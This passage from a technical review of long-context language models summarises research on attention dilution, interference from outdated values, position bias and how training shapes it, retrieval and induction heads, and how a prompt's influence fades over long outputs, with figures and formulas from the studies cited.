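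A small share of competitors caused most of the loss in accuracy. On questions that people had typed into Google, with 128,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.0% when all the filler was repeated sentences. It scored 72.5% when competitors made up a tenth of the filler and 62.0% when they made up all of it, so the first tenth caused 58% of the total loss.

To explain this, Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in the heads that retrieve information. The evidence scored about 7 to 10 higher than the repeated sentences, but only 2 to 3 higher than the competitors. On average, the competitors scored 5.83 higher than the repeated sentences, so one competing token drew as much attention as about 340 tokens of repeated text.

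For example, suppose the tokens in a 125-token passage of evidence have attention scores 8.5 higher than repeated text and 2.5 higher than competitors. Among 128,000 tokens of repeated text, the passage gets 83% of a head's attention. Its share falls to 10% when competitors replace a tenth of that text, and to 1% when they replace all of it. Most of the drop comes from the first tenth, as in the accuracy figures.

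This arithmetic doesn't explain another of their experiments, in which they removed text instead of replacing it. In one version, they started with 131,000 tokens, 80% of them competitors, and removed only competitors. In the other, they started with 20% competitors and removed only random passages, so the number of competing tokens stayed at about 26,000. As the total fell to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved almost equally in both versions. If competitors dominated the softmax, removing random passages should have helped much less. The first version pulled ahead only at 27,000 tokens, when it had almost no competitors left.

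Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly by shortening the context. Another possibility is that random passages also compete with the evidence for attention. The published score measurements leave this open because they compare competitors only with repeated sentences. At 128,000 tokens without any hard competitors, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, when the filler was repeated sentences, and 49.0% when it was random passages. Real text may therefore be harmful even when nobody chose it to compete. Liu's neutral filler contained no ordinary prose, so it doesn't test this.

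Competing passages can also reduce accuracy in short inputs. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 20 passages of 50 words each, about 1,500 tokens in total. Phi-2 gave exactly correct answers to 52.5% of questions when it saw only the passage with the answer, and to 24.5% when 19 strong competitors surrounded that passage. Replacing 15 of the competitors with less relevant passages raised its accuracy to 30.5%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 51.5%, 22.0% and 26.5%, though the final increase could be due to chance.

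Most of the loss therefore remained after the replacement. Length may account for some of it, but four strong competitors were still present, and in Gao and colleagues' results a few were enough to cause much of the loss. The benefit also depended on the format. With 80-word passages, replacing competitors did not change Qwen's share of exact answers.

### Repeated updates to one value

Old versions of a fact compete especially strongly for attention because they match the question as well as the current version does. Psychologists call the resulting errors proactive interference, in which earlier information disrupts recall of later information. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested this with a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art: Pollock" followed later by "visual art: Basquiat". At the end, the model had to give the latest value of every key, so each question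 had one right answer, unlike with Liu's contradictions.

As the number of updates per key rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points with each doubling. With few updates, most wrong answers were values given shortly before the latest one. With more updates, the models increasingly returned much older values or values that had never appeared. Telling them to ignore earlier updates helped only slightly.

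Softmax is a plausible reason for this. A query for "visual art" matches all 400 updates about equally well, so the model has to distinguish them by order. The latest value gets half of the attention among them only if its score is about 6 higher than the others. A preference for recent tokens helps, but RoPE provides only a weak one.

Updates also lengthen the input, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length fixed. The stream always had 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each, and they varied how many keys the model had to report on. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two keys and scored below 5% with all 46. Length can't explain that difference, but each key also had the same number of old values in both cases. The test therefore mainly shows that answering many such questions at once is harder.

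Across 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, but context window size made no detectable difference. Accuracy also depended on the order of the updates. When all updates to one key came together instead of being mixed with updates to other keys, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some number of updates and then collapsed.

The effect of competing text can also depend on its position. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that, in all 39 models it tested, earlier values disrupted recall of later ones more than the reverse. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty, so a user would have little reason to doubt an outdated value.

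### Questions that share no words with the evidence

Ordinary text draws more attention away from the evidence when the evidence matches the question poorly. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which the question and the evidence share almost no words. For example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the evidence is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To connect the two, the model has to use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki.

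Modarressi and colleagues report that models did well in contexts under 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half as high as they had in short contexts. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The researchers suggest that relevant information is harder to find through attention when a long context has no literal matches.

The dilution formula supports this explanation. If shared words give the evidence a lead of 10 over filler, one evidence token gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens and 41% among 32,000. With a lead of only 7, the token gets 52% and 3%. Either lead may be enough in a short context, but only the larger one may be enough in a long context.

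Smaller models show the same contrast between tests. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% to 17.2% as the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, while its score on a more conventional question-answering test fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. *UNREAL* (2026) found that passages chosen by a retrieval system lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages did.

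*Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, which makes a database for AI retrieval, points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge. The test therefore measures more than the ability to match different wordings. To vary the match more gradually, Chroma wrote eight versions of the evidence for each question, with similarity scores from about 0.45 to 0.83, and tested 18 models at eight input lengths. Accuracy fell faster with length when the evidence was less similar to the question, although the better models handled even the weakest matches in short inputs.

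Chroma also added distractors, which are passages that almost answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor contained advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer inputs. Claude models tended to decline to answer when uncertain, while GPT models more often gave confident wrong answers.

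Chroma attributes the decline in its tests to length, because the question and the evidence stayed the same as the input grew. But it had written the evidence to fit the topic of the surrounding text, so longer inputs also contained more related sentences. Its results also show that content matters at a fixed length, since all 18 models did better when the same surrounding sentences were put in random order. Chroma does not explain this result.

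The most realistic test in *Context Rot* used 306 questions about past conversations. Every model did better with about 300 tokens of relevant conversation than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. This is good evidence for context rot, but the full history was longer and also contained more competing text, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

### Retrieval and reasoning

For retrieval, the two accounts are largely compatible, because unrelated tokens compete only weakly for attention. If the question repeats the wording of the evidence and the filler looks nothing like it, thousands of extra tokens can have almost no effect, as Liu found. When the match is weaker or the filler is ordinary prose, each added token takes a little more attention away from the evidence.

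Reasoning over several facts, as HotpotQA requires, is harder than finding one fact, which is usually enough for Natural Questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent from Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the only filler was either repeated sentences or competitors.

| Model and questions | Repeated, 4K | Repeated, 128K | Competitors, 4K | Competitors, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 89.0 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |
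| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 86.5 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Natural Questions | 76.0 | 55.5 | 57.5 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HotpotQA | 64.5 | 51.0 | 43.0 | 18.0 |

With repeated sentences, the larger Llama lost only 2 points on single facts as the context grew, but 16.5 points on HotpotQA, where it had to combine facts. This would be expected if length hurts reasoning more than retrieval. If the only change had been that each of the two facts became as hard to find as the single fact did, HotpotQA accuracy would have fallen to about 83%, not 70%. However, the second fact often shares few words with the question, so poor retrieval could still explain part of the difference.

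Qwen2.5-7B lost 16.5 points on single facts and 7.0 on combined ones, and the smaller Llama also lost more on single facts. Longer contexts can therefore hurt retrieval substantially, and in some models they hurt it more than reasoning.

The type of filler also matters for reasoning. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% when that text was masked and 36.0% with whitespace. Whitespace has no meaning that could compete with the evidence, so competition from similar text can't account for all context rot. But neutral text of the same length did little harm, so the whitespace results from Du and colleagues probably overstate how much ordinary long text harms reasoning. Liu did not test unmasked neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so the effect of length alone at 30,000 tokens is unknown.

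## What training adds to the built-in bias

Training can strengthen a transformer's initial position bias, move it to another part of the context, or largely overcome it. An untrained network already gives tokens at both ends of the context more influence than those in the middle. Chowdhury argues that this U-shaped bias comes from the architecture and that ordinary training doesn't remove it. *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) argues instead that models come to use the middle of the context poorly by adapting to their training tasks.

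### One network before and after training

Chowdhury compared the 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with random weights and after full pretraining, averaging gradients over 200 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Both versions had a U-shaped profile of influence, but training raised the ratio of its highest point to its lowest from about 100 to about 1,000.

Training also widened the right arm of the U from a spike on the last token to a rise across the last 10 to 15% of the context, or roughly 200 to 300 tokens. The mask and residual connections can't produce this broad rise by themselves.

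The trained network's profile had sharp spikes as well. To find out what caused them, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators. The trained network showed spikes every 300 tokens, at the boundaries between documents, and the untrained network showed none. The trained network had evidently learned to detect a change of document from the text itself.

These spikes appear in the average only because Chowdhury put the boundaries at the same positions in every sequence. If the model attended strongly to a relevant sentence at position 700 in one text and 1,300 in another, averaging would flatten both peaks. The profile therefore can't show whether the model learned during training to find evidence in the middle.

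Chowdhury argues that the U persists because tokens with little influence on the prediction also produce small gradients, so the model is slower to learn to use them. But a transformer applies the same matrices at every position and learns to predict every token in a sequence. A token in the middle of the context for the last prediction is recent for an earlier one, so some of what the model learns from recent tokens should carry over to those in the middle.

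In a separate run, Chowdhury trained a new network for 100 steps and found that the middle sank further relative to the last token. That run covered only about 200,000 tokens, too few to show much about the effect of full pretraining. The tenfold increase in contrast in the fully trained network is better evidence. Training strengthened the built-in bias rather than just preserving it, which suggests that favouring the ends helped the model predict its training text.

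### Moving the answers in the training data

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of data by changing where the answers were in their small retrieval task. In one version, the item that matched the query was either first or last of the eight, with equal probability. In others, it was always first, always in the middle or always last.

The table shows results for two-layer networks with a causal mask and residual connections. The measure is the same as before: the accuracy gap between identical items, in percentage points. A network is lost in the middle if it favours both the first item (a positive figure) and the last item (a negative figure) over the middle one.

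| Answers in training | No encoding: first vs middle | No encoding: middle vs last | RoPE: first vs middle | RoPE: middle vs last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 24.7 | −0.4 | 37.9 | 0.4 |
| First or last | 27.6 | −0.6 | 47.2 | −24.1 |
| Always first | 47.8 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 0.3 |
| Always middle | 23.1 | −0.2 | −53.6 | 53.5 |
| Always last | 18.6 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −55.0 |

With RoPE, the network favored the positions where answers appeared in its training data, even when those were in the middle. It became "lost in the middle", doing worse there than at either end, only when the training answers were at both ends. The original sine-and-cosine position encoding gave similar results.

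Without a positional encoding, the network always favoured the first item. Even when every training answer had been last, it favoured the first item over the last by 20.4 points. Placing the training answers first roughly doubled its preference for the start, but no training data made it prefer the middle or the end. Wu and colleagues conclude that a causal mask only introduces a bias towards the start, which training can strengthen but not redirect. Some researchers had proposed that the mask lets a network work out positions as an encoding would.

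The causal mask wasn't necessary for the U-shape either. A network with sine-and-cosine position encoding and no mask, trained on data with answers at both ends, favoured the first item over the middle one by 29.3 points and the last over the middle one by 26.4. Without a mask or position encoding, the same data produced no bias, because the network had no information about order.

One result doesn't fit this pattern. A ten-layer network with RoPE and residual connections showed a U-shaped "lost in the middle" bias after training on evenly spread answers. It favoured the first item over the middle one by 17.9 points, and the last over the middle one by 15.3. Of the networks tested, this one is the most like a real language model. But the U-shape did not appear when the items were harder to tell apart, so it may depend on the task as well as the network's design.

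### Two kinds of memory task

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang borrowed their training tasks from experiments on human memory, in which people also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random weights on lists of 64 nouns:

- In free recall, the model has to output the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally.
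- In running span, it has to output the last $n$ nouns, with $n$ chosen at random from 1 to 7. If each $n$ is equally likely, the last noun is part of every answer and the seventh from last is part of only one in seven.
- The combined task asks for the last $n$ nouns and then for the whole list.

Running span produced recency, as expected, since the task never tests the start of the list. Free recall produced primacy in the order of the answers, where models tended to begin with the first nouns and then continue in the original order. Accuracy was nearly perfect at every position. The correct answers in training were in random order, so the data didn't favor starting with the first nouns. If the software always picked the most probable noun, even a slight preference for the first one would be enough to produce this pattern.

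The combined task gave both GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. The higher accuracy at the end of the list matches the task's extra demand on the last seven nouns, but nothing in the data matches the higher accuracy at the start, since the task never favoured the first nouns. Llama still recalled almost everything, although it began its answers from either end of the list.

The researchers therefore attribute primacy to the combination of a task that draws evenly on all positions and a model that reads in one direction. To test this, they trained two other designs on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, showed strong primacy. T5, a transformer whose encoder has no causal mask, began its answers from all positions about equally often. The comparison supports their explanation, though the two networks differ in much more than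 reading direction. By their account, primacy in these experiments comes partly from the architecture.

They then tested the role of attention sinks by disabling layers in which the first token received over 80% of a head's attention. Free recall worsened across the whole list, especially at the first noun, while running span did not change significantly. In the combined task, both GPT-2 models lost the U-shape and much of their accuracy, while Llama lost accuracy only near the start.

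Salvatore, Wang and Zhang conclude that sinks help models retrieve information from the whole context. But disabling a layer removes everything its heads do, and recall of 64 nouns has further to fall than recall of at most seven. A more precise test on GPT-2 Small disrupted attention to one position at a time. This reduced recall only near that position, except when the position was the first token, which reduced recall everywhere. One would also expect this if the sink only absorbs unused attention.

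To get closer to ordinary text prediction, the researchers also had models fill in the missing part of a sequence of symbols. Models reached almost perfect accuracy when the gaps were spread evenly and when they were near the end. A mixture of the two produced a clear U-shaped accuracy curve in the GPT-2 models and a much weaker one in Llama. A larger model can apparently handle both kinds of gap without losing much accuracy in the middle of the sequence.

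### Bias inside the layers of trained models

Rahimi and colleagues measured how recency bias grows from layer to layer in GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They slid a window of ten words along each text so that every word appeared once at every position, and differences between words could not be mistaken for differences between positions. Then they changed the input step by step from blank vectors to the real words and calculated how much of the resulting change in the prediction passed through each position in each layer.

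In the early layers, the last fifth of the window accounted for about 30 to 40% of the effect, compared with 20% if all positions counted equally. By the final layer, almost all of the effect passed through the last word. The first fifth's share exceeded 25% in early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo and then declined. The middle had even less effect with windows of 50 words.

The profiles for eight natural texts and one story with its words in random order correlated at more than 0.99. A tall peak at the last word makes such correlations high even when other positions differ somewhat. More importantly, the study had no untrained networks for comparison. A bias learned in training would also survive scrambling the words, because the weights stay the same. The result therefore shows that the bias comes from the model rather than the text, but not whether it is built in or learned.

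### Heads that find text by its content

Training also produces heads that work against position bias by finding tokens by their content. The best understood are induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next.

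This takes two heads in different layers. The first head attends from "Lovelace" to the previous token and adds the information "comes after Ada" to the representation of "Lovelace". In a later layer, the induction head uses a query from the second "Ada" to find the token that carries this information, "Lovelace", and copies it. One layer isn't enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "Lovelace" and the second "Ada" initially have no information in common.

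In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested whether such heads can retrieve words from the middle of a list. They gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated the middle word, and averaged the predictions over 5,000 orders. Several models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated one in the list, although it was about 250 positions from either end. Llama-3.1-8B instead gave nearly equal probabilities to words across the list.

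The table shows the average probability (in per cent) of that word for three instruction-tuned models. If the probability were split equally among the 500 words, each would get 0.2%.

| Model | 1 induction head disabled | 100 induction heads disabled | 100 other heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.30 | 1.42 | 6.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.35 | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.59 |

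Disabling other heads made the pattern stronger, so the loss of the pattern isn't a general effect of disabling heads. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, found that disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling random ones in 13 of 16 comparisons. But disabling either kind often made the last words in the list more likely, so removing induction heads didn't simply expose a hidden recency bias.

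The same heads matter when the model has to repeat a list. After ten examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moved correctly from one letter to the next 98% of the time when repeating lists of 14 letters. That rate fell to 28% without 50 of its induction heads, but only to 90% without 50 random heads.

Models may rely on induction heads more as their context grows. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling these heads harmed predictions more at later positions in a 4,096-token context. Models can also reuse earlier text without copying it exactly. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or concepts. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

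### Retrieval heads

A related group, retrieval heads, copies the answer to a question from a long context. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them by hiding a sentence in unrelated text and asking about it. A head copies a token if the token it attends to most is part of the hidden sentence and is also the token the model is generating. Its score is the share of the sentence that it copies:

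$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|},$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies. A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9.

Only about 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1 on average. Disabling the 50 strongest, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the attention sink, which they seem to default to when they find no match.

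*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) repeated the test with a random five-character code placed at five depths in contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both found the code every time. With its 87 retrieval heads disabled, OLMo-2 never found it. With 58 retrieval heads disabled, Qwen2.5 found it 58% of the time. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had no effect on either model.

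The perfect scores show that learned heads can overcome a U-shaped influence profile, at least on an easy task in a fairly short context. OLMo-2 failed completely, even on codes near the start and end, where the built-in bias should have helped most. Evidently, a model needs heads that match content to copy a specific code, however much average influence the code's position has.

These heads seem to cope with distance by relying on the numbers that RoPE turns most slowly, where the penalty for distance is smallest. When Bayram set those numbers (32 of the 128 in each head) to zero in 30 of OLMo-2's retrieval heads, accuracy fell from 100% to 17.5%. Zeroing 32 random numbers in each head instead left it at 98%.

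Retrieval heads form during pretraining. In OLMo-2, Bayram counted about 100 of them until the model had processed roughly 2 trillion tokens, after which the number rose abruptly to between 300 and 449. The size of this jump is uncertain because the count depends on the test settings, and the finished model had only 87 in another test. Wenhao Wu and colleagues found that models later trained on longer contexts kept using largely the same retrieval heads.

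### Default or adaptation

Both accounts predict that a model with a causal mask will favour the start of its context when its training data favour no position, and most of the small networks did. But if the U-shape is a default that training can't remove, it should appear whatever the training data, but only in models with a causal mask. If it is an adaptation, the bias should follow the position of useful information in the data, with or without a mask.

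Wu and colleagues' results support adaptation on both points when the network has a positional encoding. The built-in bias explains more when the network has no positional encoding, and perhaps also in the ten-layer network with RoPE. It also explains how much each position influences an untrained model's output, but content-matching heads can make the pattern of accuracy differ from the pattern of influence.

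Applying these results to large language models requires knowing where useful information lies in ordinary text. Nearby words usually help most in predicting the next one, so training can teach models to favor recent words. Wu and colleagues suggest that people also tend to put important information at the beginning and end of what they write, but say the pattern in natural language is still unclear. A direct test would be to train two identical models on the same documents, with the important passages moved to the middle for one model, and compare the models' accuracy by position.

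Existing models provide only indirect evidence of what training adds. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B both combine a causal mask, residual connections and RoPE, yet only Llama consistently favours the start. This suggests that training matters, although the models also differ in details such as depth. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B through further pretraining on long texts. At first, the model was worst at predicting answers when the evidence was 30 to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. This weakness shrank substantially as training continued, so the architecture did not make this part of the bias permanent.

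## How the prompt's influence fades during long outputs

As a model writes a long output, the tokens it has generated outnumber those in the prompt and take a growing share of the attention. In small models, the prompt's influence on the internal representations fades at the same time. But the prompt can also affect later output indirectly, through the text it has already shaped. In reasoning models, a drop in attention to the prompt doesn't reliably predict a worse answer.

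### The prompt's share of attention

With uniform attention, a prompt of $P$ tokens holds a share of

$$\frac{P}{P+t}$$

after the model has generated $t$ tokens. If prompt tokens score $g$ higher than generated ones, each counts as $e^g$ tokens, so $Pe^g$ replaces $P$ in the formula. The table gives the share for a prompt of 500 tokens.

| Generated tokens | Uniform attention | Prompt tokens score 2 higher |
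|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 88% |
| 1,500 | 25% | 71% |
| 4,500 | 10% | 45% |
| 49,500 | 1% | 7% |

The higher score delays the decline but doesn't stop it. Once $t$ is much larger than $Pe^g$, each doubling of the output roughly halves the prompt's share. This is ordinary attention dilution, except that the filler is the model's own text about the same task, which may compete for attention more strongly than unrelated prose. The filler also lies between the prompt and the point of prediction, so any preference for recent tokens reduces the prompt's share further.

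### Two prompts followed by the same text

It is harder to measure how much of a prompt remains in the model's internal state, because two prompts normally lead to two different outputs. A difference in the model's state could then come from the prompts or from the outputs. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, avoids this problem by following both prompts with the same human-written text. (The title refers to the idea that a black hole keeps almost no trace of the matter that formed it.) Any remaining difference must come from the prompts:

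$$\Delta_l(t) = h_l(x'c,\,t) - h_l(xc,\,t).$$

Here $h_l(xc, t)$ is the representation after layer $l$ at the $t$-th token of the text $c$, which follows prompt $x$. Xiang averages this difference over eight texts to isolate the part they share, and finds that its magnitude falls roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$. Each time $t$ doubles, the magnitude halves if $\alpha = 1$ and falls by 29% if $\alpha = 0.5$.

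The paired prompts differed in one word, in phrasing or in language, or were two unrelated sentences. The prompts averaged about 30 tokens, and the text that followed ran to 1,024 tokens for the Pythia models and 2,048 for Qwen2.5. The table shows $\alpha$, averaged over the four kinds of pair.

| Model | First layer | Third layer | Last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
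| Pythia-160M, trained | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1B, untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1B, trained | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Beyond the first layers, exponents were about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones, so training made the prompt's influence fade faster. In the last measured layer of Pythia-160M, doubling the text reduced the difference by 37% after training and 22% before. The rate hardly depended on how much the prompts differed. In the same trained layer, the exponent was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for prompts that differed by one word.

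Part of this decay comes from the differences changing direction rather than shrinking. Averaging over texts cancels differences that point in different directions. Without that cancellation, the exponents in the deeper layers of Pythia-160M drop from 0.58–0.67 to 0.52–0.57.

A more serious limitation is that the texts were Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompts. A well-trained model should learn to ignore an irrelevant opening sentence, so some of the faster fading may reflect good prediction. Xiang got similar exponents, within 0.1, in a preliminary run with text the model had generated from the prompt. But the main measurements used only models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions, so the rates may not apply to a chat model with a system prompt.

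### A bound that is too loose to test

Xiang also proves an upper limit on the difference after the last layer, $L$:

$$\|\Delta_L(t)\| \le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}.$$

The constant $C_L$ depends on the model's weights but not on $t$ or $P$. Since $t$ outgrows any power of its logarithm, the difference must fall almost as fast as $1/t$ in the long run. The proof assumes that attention scores stay bounded, so it doesn't cover ALiBi or Scalable-Softmax. It also assumes that representations don't come close to zero before normalisation, because normalising them would then magnify small differences.

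The bound is uninformative at the lengths Xiang measured. With 12 layers and 1,000 tokens, the logarithmic factor alone is about $10^{14}$. The proof also uses the same limit on attention weights as Veličković and colleagues' theorem. With a score spread of $\delta$, this limit caps the prompt's share at $Pe^{\delta}/(P+t)$, which falls below 1 only when the output is longer than about $Pe^{\delta}$ tokens. In the first three layers of the trained Pythia-160M, the median spread is 17 to 18, so a 30-token prompt would need an output of more than 700 million tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't predict or contradict the exponents of trained models.

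### Direct and relayed influence

A later token can get information from the prompt by two paths. It can attend to the prompt itself (the direct path) or to an intermediate token that has already absorbed information from the prompt (the relay path).

Relay explains why the prompt fades slowly in untrained models. Xiang describes it with a simplified network in which attention is uniform and $\delta_l(i)$ now stands for the difference at the $i$-th token after layer $l$, starting from $\delta_0 = 0$:

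$$\delta_l(i) = \delta_{l-1}(i) + \frac{g_l}{P+i}\Big(P + \sum_{j=1}^{i}\delta_{l-1}(j)\Big).$$

The $P$ in the brackets is the direct contribution, the sum is the relayed one, and $g_l$ is the strength of the layer. With a prompt of 30 tokens and two layers of strength 1, the direct contribution falls from 0.60 to 0.06 as the context grows from 100 to 1,000 tokens. The relayed contribution falls only from 0.36 to 0.10, because all the tokens after the prompt still carry traces of it. More layers allow more relays and slow the decline further. With one fitted strength per layer, this model closely reproduces the curves of the untrained Pythia-1B.

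Xiang then separated the direct and relay paths in Pythia-160M. In the last measured layer of the untrained network, relay made up 97% of the squared difference at the end of the text. It barely decayed, with an exponent of 0.01 compared with 0.68 for the direct path. After 512 training steps, relay decayed faster, with an exponent of 0.38. Xiang concludes that training suppresses relay.

The fully trained network is harder to interpret. Relay still made up 53% of the squared difference, but both paths decayed more slowly (0.41 for direct, 0.23 for relay) than their sum (0.63), because the two contributions point in partly opposite directions late in the text and partly cancel. Attention weights can't replace this analysis, since they miss relay in the untrained network and are dominated by sinks in the trained one.

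### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added

$$\ln\frac{n}{P}$$

to the scores that later tokens give the prompt, where $n$ is the number of tokens in view. This multiplies each prompt token's exponential by $n/P$. If attention is otherwise uniform, the prompt then keeps about half of it at any length.

In the last measured layer of Pythia-160M, the adjustment lowered the exponent $\alpha$ from 0.35 to 0.06 in the untrained model and from 0.65 to 0.25 in the trained one. Tuning the adjustment for each head, so that attention to the prompt stopped falling, lowered the trained model's $\alpha$ to −0.01. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the later text, which lowered the trained model's $\alpha$ only to 0.53. The two boosts raised perplexity by 16% and 10%, so general damage to the model can't explain the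 difference between them.

Xiang concludes that the fading requires dilution. The evidence is strong for the untrained network, where attention is nearly uniform. In the trained network, the tuned adjustment cancels any fall in attention to the prompt, whatever its cause. A learned preference for recent text could also cause such a fall, so the adjustment's effect doesn't show that dilution is the only cause. The adjustment also raised perplexity by at least 140%, so the network was no longer working normally.

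Attention sinks are another possible cause, because attention absorbed by the first token is not available to the rest of the prompt, but in Pythia-160M the fading sped up before the sink formed. The exponent in the last measured layer rose from 0.41 at step 128 to 0.68 at step 512, while the first token received at most 0.3% of the attention in every layer checked until step 1,000. The sink grew only after that, and the exponent was 0.66 at the end of training, so the sink's growth did not speed up the fading in that layer.

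### What persists in the text

Xiang's theorem compares two prompts followed by identical text. In ordinary use, the prompt influences the text that follows, so different prompts lead to different text. If a prompt asks for French, the first few words are likely to be French, and the model then predicts each later word from context that includes those French words. The output can stay in French even if the prompt's direct influence is gone.

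Xiang tested how long a prompt's influence lasts by letting models generate freely and training a simple classifier to tell from a short window of text which of two prompts had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160M, where guessing would give 50%. It could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in detail, phrasing or genre. When both prompts were followed by the same text, the effect of changing the language faded about as fast as the effect of changing a single word. The language therefore seems to persist through the text already generated rather than through a lasting internal trace of the prompt.

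The test covered only three scenes. The classifier used only which tokens occurred, so it could have missed subtler traces of the prompt, such as a plot that still follows it. The generated text also does not reliably carry the prompt's influence forward. In Qwen, between 4 and 11 of the 32 outputs per scene switched language partway through.

### Reasoning and instructions

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, which should dilute its attention to the user's instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied instructions with constraints that are easy to check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. When they asked models to reason step by step first, accuracy fell for 13 of 14 models on IFEval, a set of 541 such prompts, and for every model on a set of more complicated instructions. The size of the drop on IFEval varied: Llama-3-8B's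 accuracy fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 85.2% to 84.3%.

The researchers then measured "constraint attention", the average attention weight on the prompt tokens that state the constraints. This weight was usually lower while the model wrote its answer if it had reasoned first. In the two small models whose results they plot, the drop was larger on average when reasoning had made the answer worse than when it had made the answer better.

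Any added text would lower this average, so a drop alone is weak evidence. The larger drop in attention when models failed is more informative, but it doesn't fit a simple dilution account, in which longer reasoning should do more harm. Across 13 models and both sets of instructions, the correlation between reasoning length and the change in score was between −0.18 and 0.15, so length explained at most about 3% of the variance. Li and colleagues also examined the failures and found that models often broke a constraint by adding a helpful explanation or translation, or by concentrating on content and neglecting simple rules. Lower attention to a constraint could be a sign of these mistakes rather than their cause. The study did not manipulate attention to test this.

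*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, by Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), also found that low attention to the prompt did not work as a warning sign. It was used to predict which outputs of OPT-2.7B, an older open model, would become highly repetitive. It scored 0.31, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so low attention was more typical of the outputs that did not become highly repetitive. The outputs tested had at most 120 tokens, however, and repetition is only one way an output can fail.

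Comparing long and short chains of reasoning can be misleading too, because harder problems tend to need longer chains. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) measures this effect on mathematics problems. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the chains still unfinished at 4,096 tokens had improved by 8.5 points. Accuracy fell because the chains that finished in between were more often correct and were no longer counted.

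### Reasoning about images

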